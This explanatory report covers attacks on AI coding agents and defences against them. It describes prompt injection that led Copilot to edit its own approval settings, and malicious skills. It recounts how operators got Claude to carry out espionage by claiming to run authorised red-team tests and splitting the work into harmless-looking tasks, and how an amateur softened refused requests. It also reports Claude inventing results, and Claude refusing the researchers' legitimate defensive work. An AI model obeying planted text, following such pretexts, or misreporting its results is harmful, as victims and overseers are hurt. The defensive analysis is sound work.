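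The Nx team stopped using long-lived tokens to publish releases, and a person now has to approve each release with a second form of identification. Code from outside contributors also needs approval before it can run in the project's workflows. These changes make it harder to publish another malicious Nx package, but they don't stop other malware from starting an agent with its checks off. Removing the option to turn off those checks would have helped only a little, since the malware already had the developer's access and could read the same files itself.

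### An agent that could loosen its own approval settings

In the Nx attack, the malware was already running on the victim's machine. A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, let an outsider reach an agent's settings through the agent itself.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains how this worked in Visual Studio Code, an editor in which Copilot runs. The editor let users review each change the agent made and keep or undo it, but the agent had already saved the change. Because the editor reloaded its settings as soon as the settings file changed, an edit to that file took effect before the user saw it. An attacker could plant instructions in something the agent would read, such as a public bug report, and lead it to edit the file, for example to make the editor approve all later tool calls automatically.

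Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (12 August 2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft knew of no exploitation at the time. The advisory covers only Visual Studio 2022, a separate product from Visual Studio Code, and Microsoft fixed the flaw there in version 17.14.12. The detail about approval settings comes from GitHub, which credits two of the three researchers named in Microsoft's advisory.

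Visual Studio Code first stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder. Then, on 11 September, Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) announced that the agent would ask before editing sensitive files, including many configuration files. Two months later, Microsoft disclosed that an attacker could bypass these sensitive-file protections. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists every version before 1.105.0 as affected. stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) records another bypass in June 2026, this time through the handling of file paths. Protections like these work only if the editor recognises sensitive files every time, so it is safer for the operating system to deny the agent write access to its settings.

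### Malicious skills

An attacker can also persuade a user to install harmful instructions packaged as a skill. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when the skill's description matches the task. Anyone can publish one on a marketplace, and it runs with the user's access. A malicious skill changes the files an agent runs on and misrepresents their purpose. One skill, advertised as a secure backup for credentials, sent private keys to the attacker.

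Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Having a capable model read every skill in full is expensive, and a few harmful lines can get lost in pages of harmless documentation. Their method, Locate-and-Judge, therefore begins by splitting each skill into pieces such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A very small language model reads the whole skill, and the program records its attention weights, which determine how much each token influences the model's output. The score of a piece $s$ is

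$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i \in s} A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the average attention on token $i$. A 40-token paragraph with an average of 0.002 scores 0.08, while a 10-token command with an average of 0.01 scores 0.10 and ranks higher. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judges the five highest-ranked pieces, and the program flags the skill if any of them looks malicious enough.

The method assumes that a planted instruction can work only if the model attends to it. This is plausible, but the model that ranks the pieces is much smaller than the agents that would run the skill, and they may attend to different things.

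Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 49 were openly malicious and 82 hid their purpose behind an apparently useful function. Another 80 were offensive security tools with legitimate uses, 27 were false alarms, and the reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121. The reported precision of 83% counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would fall to 47%.

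The researchers compared Locate-and-Judge with the same judging model reading each skill in full:

| | Locate-and-Judge | Reading in full |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden malicious skills found (of 82) | 68 (83%) | 37 (45%) |
| Openly malicious skills found (of 49) | 41 (84%) | 44 (90%) |
| All confirmed malicious skills found (of 131) | 109 (83%) | 81 (62%) |
| Estimated cost of the whole scan | $34 | $76 |

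These percentages overstate how much either method catches, because they count only malicious skills that at least one of the methods found. Nobody knows how many both missed. In a laboratory test on 21 skills in which the researchers had planted harmful instructions, Locate-and-Judge caught 11 and full reading caught 10, with no false alarms from either. Locate-and-Judge might therefore miss about half of the malicious skills in circulation.

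Two commercial scanners did much worse than Locate-and-Judge. On a sample with 65 malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge found 62, SkillSpector found 13 and Cisco's scanner found 10. The sample favoured Locate-and-Judge because it came from skills that the researchers' own two methods had flagged, but the commercial scanners still did poorly, missing at least 80% of the known malicious skills.

Of the 82 hidden skills, 35 stole credentials and 34 installed malware. Most didn't try to disable the agent's constraints, and only four bypassed a sandbox or other safety controls. An agent normally follows a skill's instructions, so the attacker often needs only to add another step.

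Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Etteib and colleagues confirmed about one in 1,000, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380, or about one in 630. But *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that a single campaign had planted more than 800 in one marketplace, ClawHub, roughly a fifth of its skills at the time. A few prolific attackers can change the figure quickly. They also make the attacks look alike. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A scanner tuned to detect fake prerequisites would do well on today's marketplace but could fail against a new campaign.

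Scanning for malice also misses skills written in good faith that have too much access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes a skill author's intent from the powers the skill grants, and cites earlier work showing that most of 473 popular skills had at least one configuration that would carry out a malicious action. The harm from a skill that misleads an agent therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

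### Applying the reference monitor to an agent

Operating-system designers have long handled programs they can't trust by using a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. The US government standard reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25* requires this monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

Consider an agent that fixes bugs in a company's software. A monitor for it might enforce these rules:

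| Resource | Agent may do alone | Needs a person's approval | Agent may never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project code | Read and edit | Delete whole folders | |
| Its permission settings | Read | | Write |
| The monitor's rules and log | | | Read or write |
| Skills | Read installed ones | Install or update one | Edit one |
| Passwords and keys | | Have the monitor use one for a stated task | Read them |
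| Internet | Read sites on an approved list | Contact any other site | |
| Software releases | Prepare one | Publish one | |

The agent can't write to its permission settings, even with approval. A person has to change them in a separate program, because the agent might misdescribe the change or ask for approval after a long series of harmless requests. This rule would have blocked the Copilot attack because, even if the agent had read the planted instructions and attempted the edit, the edit would have failed.

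The monitor works only if the agent can't bypass it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that every tool call has to pass through. In real products, agents can act by more than one route. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that its sandbox restricts the agent's terminal commands but doesn't cover every tool, and that in some sessions the software approves certain commands before checking the user's rules. The Nx malware bypassed the agents' checks by choosing how to start the agents. An organisation can reduce this risk by setting permission levels centrally and preventing users from selecting the ones it has blocked. But malware could bring its own agent, so the operating system also has to restrict what any program running under the developer's account can reach.

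ARM runs in a separate process and doesn't let the agent edit its rules, to protect the monitor from change. A written instruction to the model has no such protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, concludes that a monitor can't be part of the prompt, because the model receives the rule in the same input as the hostile text the rule is meant to control. Using another model as the monitor solves only part of the problem. That model can run outside the agent, but it still has to read text the agent wrote, which an attacker may be able to influence.

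A model is also much too large to verify. Fixed rules are easier to verify, and *Tether* (2026) uses a mathematical proof system to check the rules of a monitor for agents that work in a terminal. A single terminal command can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere, so another part of Tether, which the proof doesn't cover, first has to work out what the command will do. If that part is wrong, the monitor can follow its verified rules and still approve a harmful command.

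### What a valid signature does not prove

Before an agent loads a file, a monitor can check whether anyone has altered it. The monitor computes a hash, a short number calculated from the file's entire contents, and compares it with the hash recorded when a person approved the file. With a good hash function, changing even one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The recorded hash has to be stored where an attacker can't change it, or the attacker can replace both the file and the hash.

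A digital signature also links the hash to a publisher. The publisher signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}}, H(\text{file})\big), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}}, H(\text{file}), s\big) = \text{true or false}$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $s$ is the signature. This check detects any change made to a downloaded model's weights after signing, including removal of the refusal direction. An administrator can also sign the approved version of a settings file and configure the agent's software to start only with that version.

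A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed that exact file. The publisher of a malicious skill can sign it, as can someone distributing a model whose refusals they have removed. An attacker who steals the key can also put a valid signature on a malicious file. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so software that doesn't separately check for the latest version may accept it. Checking the weights doesn't detect changes to the system prompt, the skills or the options used to start the agent.

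The Nx attack shows that software also has to act on the result of a provenance check. npm lets publishers attach signed provenance, a record of where a package was built. The malicious Nx versions had none, so the maintainers could tell that these versions had not come from the project's own release system. But npm did not require provenance, so people could still install them. Nx now checks provenance itself when it runs its latest version. Even an enforced check might not have been enough, because the attackers stole the token by running a script inside Nx's release workflow. They might have been able to publish from there and obtain genuine provenance for malicious code. The manual approval that Nx added addresses that possibility.

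### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

In the Copilot attack, the harmful instructions were in material the agent had good reason to read, so checking the agent's own files would not have detected them. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, instead limits what such material can influence.

It uses two language models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and can arrange tool calls, but it never reads untrusted text. The other, the reader, can read that text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

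Suppose a user asks an agent to email the quarterly figures to the client named in some meeting notes. Before anything opens the notes, the planner writes four steps: open the notes, have the reader extract the client's address, open the figures, and send them to that address. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to send the company's passwords as well, it may fool the reader, but the reader can only fill in the address, so it can't add a step that opens the password file.

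The separation protects the sequence of actions, but the planted text could still make the reader return the attacker's address. To protect the data as well, the software records that the address came from the notes. A rule can then restrict confidential figures to known clients and require a person to approve any other recipient.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal analysis of agents and monitors, explains why the restriction must be in place before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the model chose its own limits after reading the meeting notes, whoever wrote the planted text could influence that choice.

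CaMeL's design supports an argument that its protection will hold. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks used to test resistance to planted instructions. This figure measures usefulness rather than attacks stopped. The defence doesn't cause all of the remaining 23% of failures, since even an unprotected agent fails some tasks. But some jobs don't fit a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner can't work out the steps without reading the email.

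Skills are an even worse fit for CaMeL. Etteib and colleagues point out that a skill has to instruct the planner in order to work, so treating it as data would make it useless. CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest, so the planner treats even a harmful request from the user as trusted.

Progent, as *ConfGuard* describes it, limits each agent to the tool calls its task needs and stops attacks from silently widening that list. MELON runs the task again with the user's request hidden and compares the actions. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which can allow or block an action based on how it came about, including which messages led to it and whether a person approved it.

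### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

All these designs leave some decisions to a person, and people get tired of making them. If a developer answers 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the developer will approve harmless requests for about 100 working days before seeing a malicious one, and by then will likely be approving out of habit.

Visual Studio Code's developers saw users turn on automatic approval for everything "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. Version 1.104 added a prominent warning and renamed the setting, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. The developers gave no figures, so it is unclear how common the problem was or whether the warning helped.

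The current version offers several ways to reduce the number of approval requests. A user can approve one website, one folder or one kind of command instead of everything, which is useful when the same harmless action recurs. A language model can also judge each call and refer only the doubtful ones to the user, although the documentation warns that it can make mistakes. The documentation also describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "not a security boundary", because disguised commands can get past the rules. Sandboxing is a better way to reduce requests, because most commands don't need approval if the agent can't reach anything valuable. However, some legitimate work will fail until someone grants more access.

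Stricter rules can't remove this trade-off. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that must answer yes or no will block some legitimate work or allow some attacks, because it can't fully determine where an instruction came from or what the user wanted. Kairos instead lets the agent continue while holding back the effects of its actions. The agent edits a temporary copy of the files, and the changes become real only after a check, whereas Copilot saved changes first and asked afterwards. With Kairos, a person could review one finished set of changes instead of approving 40 separate edits. Holding back effects works less well for actions that affect other people, since a sent email can't be recalled. Kairos can delay the email until the check, but if the agent needs the reply to continue, the whole task has to wait.

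## An espionage campaign run through an agent that was told it was doing defensive work

Protecting an agent's settings and files does little good when the attacker is the user. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. The operators lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless, so they didn't need to tamper with Claude. The main public account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

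### What the operators told Claude

The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. According to a shorter web version of Anthropic's report, they instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both accounts, they presented the work as a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Testers and intruders do many of the same things, so the requests that followed fit the story.

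The group also built a framework, a program that used Claude Code to run each campaign. After a person entered a target, Claude divided the attack into technical jobs and passed them to other instances of Claude, called sub-agents. The framework recorded progress, combined the results and moved the campaign from one stage to the next. Each sub-agent received what looked like a routine technical request and wasn't told its wider purpose.

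Suppose one sub-agent lists the services on a network, another checks whether a password works and another summarises a database. A company's own staff might ask for any of these as routine work. To recognise a theft, someone would have to see all three requests and know that the network didn't belong to the person making them.

Splitting up the work doesn't fully explain why Claude complied, though. Claude also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which a real security tester would have little reason to request. The false story that the work was defensive presumably made such tasks seem acceptable. Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the story or the division of work did more to get past Claude's constraints.

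### The decisions people kept

People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign, and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

In one of the report's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore roughly 3% to 5%, well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. Choosing targets and setting up the campaigns may account for the difference, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort, so its percentages are best read as rough estimates.

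The approval points resemble those that developers add to agents for safety, but they did not protect the victims because the attacker approved each step.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At its busiest, the operation sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally gave the rate as thousands per second in the web version and corrected it the next day.

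### Invented results

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, a need that Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The model's errors are an accidental and unreliable safeguard. An attacker can test a password in seconds, although judging whether a document is secret takes longer. Anthropic doesn't say how much time the group lost to the errors or whether the errors protected any target. Developers are also trying to make models more accurate for honest users, and any success will help attackers too.

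### What exposed the campaign

Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack led to its detection. No single request exposed the operators. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved.

Anthropic hasn't published the signals that triggered the detection. Speed alone would be weak evidence of an attack, since an honest security firm may also run automated tests around the clock. But an ordinary testing contract is unlikely to cover companies and government agencies in several countries at once. A safeguard can detect this pattern only by checking multiple tasks together, as monitors that judge a sequence of steps try to do.

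Anthropic could see the pattern and close the accounts only because Claude ran on servers Anthropic could monitor, not on the group's own machines.

After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. It also began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early and developing new ways to investigate large, distributed operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes later changes at the company. Its most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited requests in real time, such as those to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Anthropic sends riskier dual-use work through a programme that verifies defenders. Blocking individual requests should stop the most blatant ones, but much of GTG-1002's work consisted of requests that looked legitimate.

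### What outsiders can check

Critics complained that Anthropic's report contained too little detail for others to check its claims. It doesn't name the victims or include indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search their own systems for. It also doesn't give the evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state.

According to Anthropic's report, the company shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some of them may have had the missing details. Guru and colleagues later matched the group's activity to 30 techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but they also gave no indicators (traces that a defender could search for). Anthropic did publish indicators for several other groups in September 2026.

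MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, has an entry on the case titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. It describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus". The entry appears to rely on Anthropic's account, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

Anthropic also had an interest in the report's advice that security teams use more AI for defence, though admitting that spies had used its product was bad publicity. The case is reasonable evidence that the deception worked, but weaker evidence of who ran the campaign and exactly how much of the work Claude did.

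### An amateur with a stolen copy of Claude

An intruder who left his logs on someone else's server provided better evidence about what an attacker tells an agent. The server's owner found the logs and gave them to OALABS, a malware research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs include the attacker's prompts, the agents' tool calls and the models' written reasoning.

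He presented his requests as part of a red-team exercise, in which specialists imitate real attackers with the target's permission. Claude did most of the hacking, often from vague instructions. The logs document breaches of at least 14 companies but show no sign that he made any money. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, he could not access about $4 million in bitcoin because the file containing the keys was encrypted.

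The attacker was careless. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he asked Claude to edit a CV containing his full name, education and location. He was using a stolen copy of Claude that had belonged to a software developer, whose ordinary projects were still in the session history.

Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. After each one, the attacker usually toned down the request and put more emphasis on the supposed exercise. These ten blocks probably don't include every refusal. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes several by Codex alone, including a refusal to scan live targets without authorisation. As the CV shows, not every session was an attack, so these figures don't show that the safeguards stopped only ten of 1,000 harmful requests.

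Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. His story was least convincing here, because a company that pays for a security test has no use for a plan to extort it. But he called the question cybersecurity research, and Claude ranked the victims by estimated value in a report titled "Goldmine". He also got suggestions that included extortion and selling the data.

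BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that the hacker tried to steal data from the digital accounts of an individual and their family. However he described the request, Claude refused it on the grounds that authorised red-team exercises don't target specific people. Even a genuine exercise wouldn't have covered the request, so Claude didn't have to work out whether he was lying about the exercise.

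A developer could apply the same reasoning to ransom estimates and other work that no client would plausibly authorise. It wouldn't help with the earlier stages of an intrusion, because a real client might ask for the same work. OALABS observes that "who pays for the report" is often the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack.

Help Net Security reports that the researchers opposed broader refusals because they thought these would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch models. Claude had repeatedly blocked the researchers' own defensive work while they were building a tool to analyse the attacker's logs. They also said the attacker used models at least one generation old, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and could probably have done the same with a less restrictive model.

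The first part of that argument is stronger than the second. Attackers can switch models, but many apparently prefer the leading closed ones. The attacker in this case took a stolen copy of Claude, and other groups steal paying customers' access keys to it. Refusals could still reduce harm by pushing attackers towards weaker models, but they would also hinder honest security workers.

### Other false claims of permission

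Others had used this kind of cover story before either group did. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code in an extortion operation affecting at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025), the criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as security testing under official support contracts.

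SlashGear also mentions attackers who stole data from the Mexican government after claiming to be looking for a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

### Telling real authorisation from false

Permission to test a system comes from whoever controls it. A genuine agreement states which systems the testers may attack, when, and what they may do once inside. An agent usually can't see this agreement. It sees only the user's claim that the testing is authorized, which an attacker can also make.

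Probability theory makes the problem precise. If $e$ is a piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid e)}{P(\text{tester} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{attacker})}{P(e \mid \text{tester})} \times \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{tester})}$$

The last fraction is the odds that the user is an attacker before the agent considers the evidence. The fraction before it compares how often attackers and testers produce that evidence. If both always claim to have permission, that fraction equals 1, so the claim doesn't change the odds.

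Suppose 10,000 people ask for help testing a system, and 100 of them are attackers. If 95% of the honest testers can get the system's owner to confirm the test, but only 1% of the attackers can fake or steal a confirmation, then requiring confirmation would let through 9,405 testers and one attacker. It would stop the other 99 attackers but also turn away 495 honest testers, or five for each attacker stopped.

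Some of those testers would lack a confirmation for good reasons. They might be practising on their own machines or working for a client who is slow to answer. The provider could give them limited help until the confirmation arrived, such as explaining a flaw without attacking a live system.

Several kinds of information could have exposed the false claim in the OALABS case, but each has a weakness:

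| Information | What it could have revealed | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from the target's owner | That the company had not agreed to a test | Take over the owner's account and confirm the test from there |
| A list of permitted systems and dates | That the target was outside any agreed test | Forge the list, unless the provider checks it with the owner |
| The identity of the person at the keyboard | That he was not the developer whose copy of Claude he was using | Use the account of someone who has already passed the check |
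| A history of work across sessions | Break-ins at 14 companies, followed by questions about selling the data | Divide the work among several accounts |

The most direct evidence that a test is authorised is confirmation from the target's owner, because the agent can't tell on its own whether the owner agreed to it. For instance, the model provider could ask the owner to place a code on the target's website before the agent touches a live system. VPNCentral suggests that defenders look for repeated claims of authorised testing that don't match any record of an engagement. That would help a company investigate one of its own machines, but the model provider normally doesn't have those records.

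An agent could also ask the user for evidence, but this helps only if something outside the conversation can verify the answer. If the agent accepts another unverified claim, an attacker who is refused learns what to claim next.

Checking the user's identity would help, but it doesn't establish that the target has agreed to the test. It also fails if someone else takes over the account. In the OALABS case, a check on the original developer would have found a programmer with a history of harmless projects.

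### When the permission is real

A bug-bounty programme complicates the question because the owner gives permission in advance to anyone who follows its rules. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes a legitimate case from July 2026, in which researchers at the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI's internal code while taking part in OpenAI's bounty programme. They used a version of Claude with looser cyber restrictions for authorised researchers.

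They say they stopped testing after gaining access and reported the flaws without studying or downloading OpenAI's source code. OpenAI reportedly fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. A monitor that looked only at the break-in might have mistaken them for criminals, because it would have missed the permission to test and the later conduct that distinguished them.

Even a record of genuine bug bounties doesn't prove that someone is honest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A tester's permission still has to cover the particular system and action, including what happens to any data the tester finds.

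### How common these operations have become

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. They chose these from a larger set of accounts banned in that period because there was enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying the parts would have given a score of zero to someone who used Claude to build working malware but had no known victim. Adding them still gives that person a substantial score, but the result measures how concerning the case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

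The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could analyse in detail, so they can't be used to estimate what share of Claude's users are malicious or how many attackers escaped notice.

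Most of these people were using Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 for using 30 techniques, although dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many and several low-risk users used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group linked the techniques and let Claude carry them out. A safeguard that counted types of suspicious request would therefore have missed what made this group unusual.

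Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that the way GTG-1002 worked has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download software that does much of what the group's framework did. The cases include:

- a group linked to Russian espionage that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe;
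- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations;
- a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

For a month, the activist used only stolen access keys, so someone else paid for the computing and Claude's provider saw the activity under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so these cases involve its less capable models.

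Autonomy mainly let attackers work faster and against more organisations at once. People still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit from them. More autonomy did not always mean more harm, since in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

Anthropic chose these examples because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". They show that state groups, criminals and individuals have all run operations of this kind, but not how often this happens or how often a false claim of authorisation persuaded Claude to help.

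Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* examines attackers' prompt logs from Claude Code and several other coding agents, which the attackers had accidentally left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers ranged widely in skill and mostly used closed models. This supports Anthropic's view that the problem extends beyond Claude and beyond expert hackers. But Talos could study only attackers careless enough to expose their logs, and they may not resemble those who hide them.

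## Monitors that judge a sequence of steps instead of one request

A monitor that checks each request separately would have been unlikely to flag much of GTG-1002's work. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy, a monitor that reads each new request together with all the earlier ones and judges them as a whole.

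### Rereading the conversation at every step

To test the idea, the researchers built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 agent, image-generation and question-answering tasks. Each task comes with a version split into steps that look harmless. Attacks using the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, now an old model.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) later reused the agent tasks that Chen and colleagues had adapted from AgentHarm. This part of the dataset has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences have three to thirteen steps, with a median of seven, and a label marks the step at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

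A sequential monitor checks each new request together with all the earlier ones, then either lets the agent continue or stops it. A conventional filter checks each request separately. The monitor runs outside the agent, so a provider can add it to an existing model, whereas training the agent to infer the user's goal means changing the model.

Rereading is expensive in long conversations. If a conversation has $N$ messages of $L$ tokens each, a filter that reads each message once reads $NL$ tokens, but a monitor that starts again from the beginning every time reads

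$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{L\,N(N+1)}{2}$$

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message processes 105,000 tokens over 20 messages of 500 tokens each, compared with 10,000 if it reads each message only once. Over 100 messages, it processes about 2.5 million tokens instead of 50,000. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is usually smaller in practice, but a provider still needs a cheap model to do the reading.

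Chen and colleagues therefore used small models with carefully written instructions. Their best monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. They report that the monitor remained robust when they mixed many unrelated tasks into the attacks and used automated red-teaming to look for ways past it. They call defending against these attacks "surprisingly easy".

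### How weak evidence adds up

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the earlier steps matter. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a harmful plan, and each step of the work is 1.5 times likelier under a harmful plan than under an honest one. Each step then multiplies the odds of a harmful plan by 1.5, so after $n$ steps

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 1.5^n$$

| Steps the monitor has seen | Chance that the plan is harmful |
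|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 25 | 72% |

The user is almost certainly honest after one step, but after 20 steps the chance of a harmful plan is about 25%, which justifies reviewing the account but probably not closing it. If the attacker splits those 20 steps across four accounts, five each, a monitor that sees only one account estimates the chance at 0.08%.

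The calculation assumes that the steps are independent once we know whether the plan is harmful, so seeing one step doesn't change how likely the next one is. Real work often violates this assumption. A security tester who lists the services on a network will very probably check them for known flaws next, because both steps belong to the same routine. The second step therefore adds almost no evidence. If all 20 steps came as one such package, they would count as a single piece of evidence and the chance would stay at 0.015%.

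The assumption can also make the evidence look too weak. Copying the layout of a supplier's invoice and changing the bank details on a payment form are each ordinary office work, but together they suggest fraud much more strongly than two separate weak signals would. A program that multiplies a score for each step misses this combination, which a language model can notice by rereading both steps.

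In this model, unrelated tasks that honest and malicious users are equally likely to request multiply the odds of a harmful plan by 1, leaving them unchanged. But if an attacker adds 20 tasks that are each only 0.9 times as likely under a harmful plan as under an honest one, the estimated chance of a harmful plan falls from 25% to about 4%, although all the harmful steps are still there. A good monitor therefore must not treat harmless work as an excuse for the rest.

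Accumulating evidence also fails if the individual steps contain none. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that tracks evidence over a conversation. The monitor caught 12.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean conversations. The attacks in that audit differ from those in DecomposedHarm, so the result doesn't contradict the 93% figure, but it shows that a longer memory isn't enough by itself.

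### An independent test, including when the alarm comes

Pramod and colleagues turned the DecomposedHarm agent tasks into full transcripts, using Google's Gemma 4 to write the agent's messages and simulate its tools. They scored each monitor on whether it caught the attack and when. The first alarm counts as well timed if it falls within the harm window, which lasts from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that completes the attack. In one 72-message example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68.

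The table gives results for several ways of instructing Gemma 4 to act as the monitor, with thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Attacks caught | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The action in it | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The combined intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
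| Quotations picked from the conversation | The quotations | 93% | 50% |

The second row is closest to Chen and colleagues' approach, and its 96% broadly supports their result. Pramod and colleagues also found that sequential monitors using a model with only two billion parameters still separated harmful from harmless sessions well, which supports the claim that monitoring can require little compute.

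But a monitor that read only the latest message caught 78%. Many steps in DecomposedHarm are apparently not very well disguised. Pramod and colleagues found that in many transcripts the agent did something concretely harmful several requests before the labelled one.

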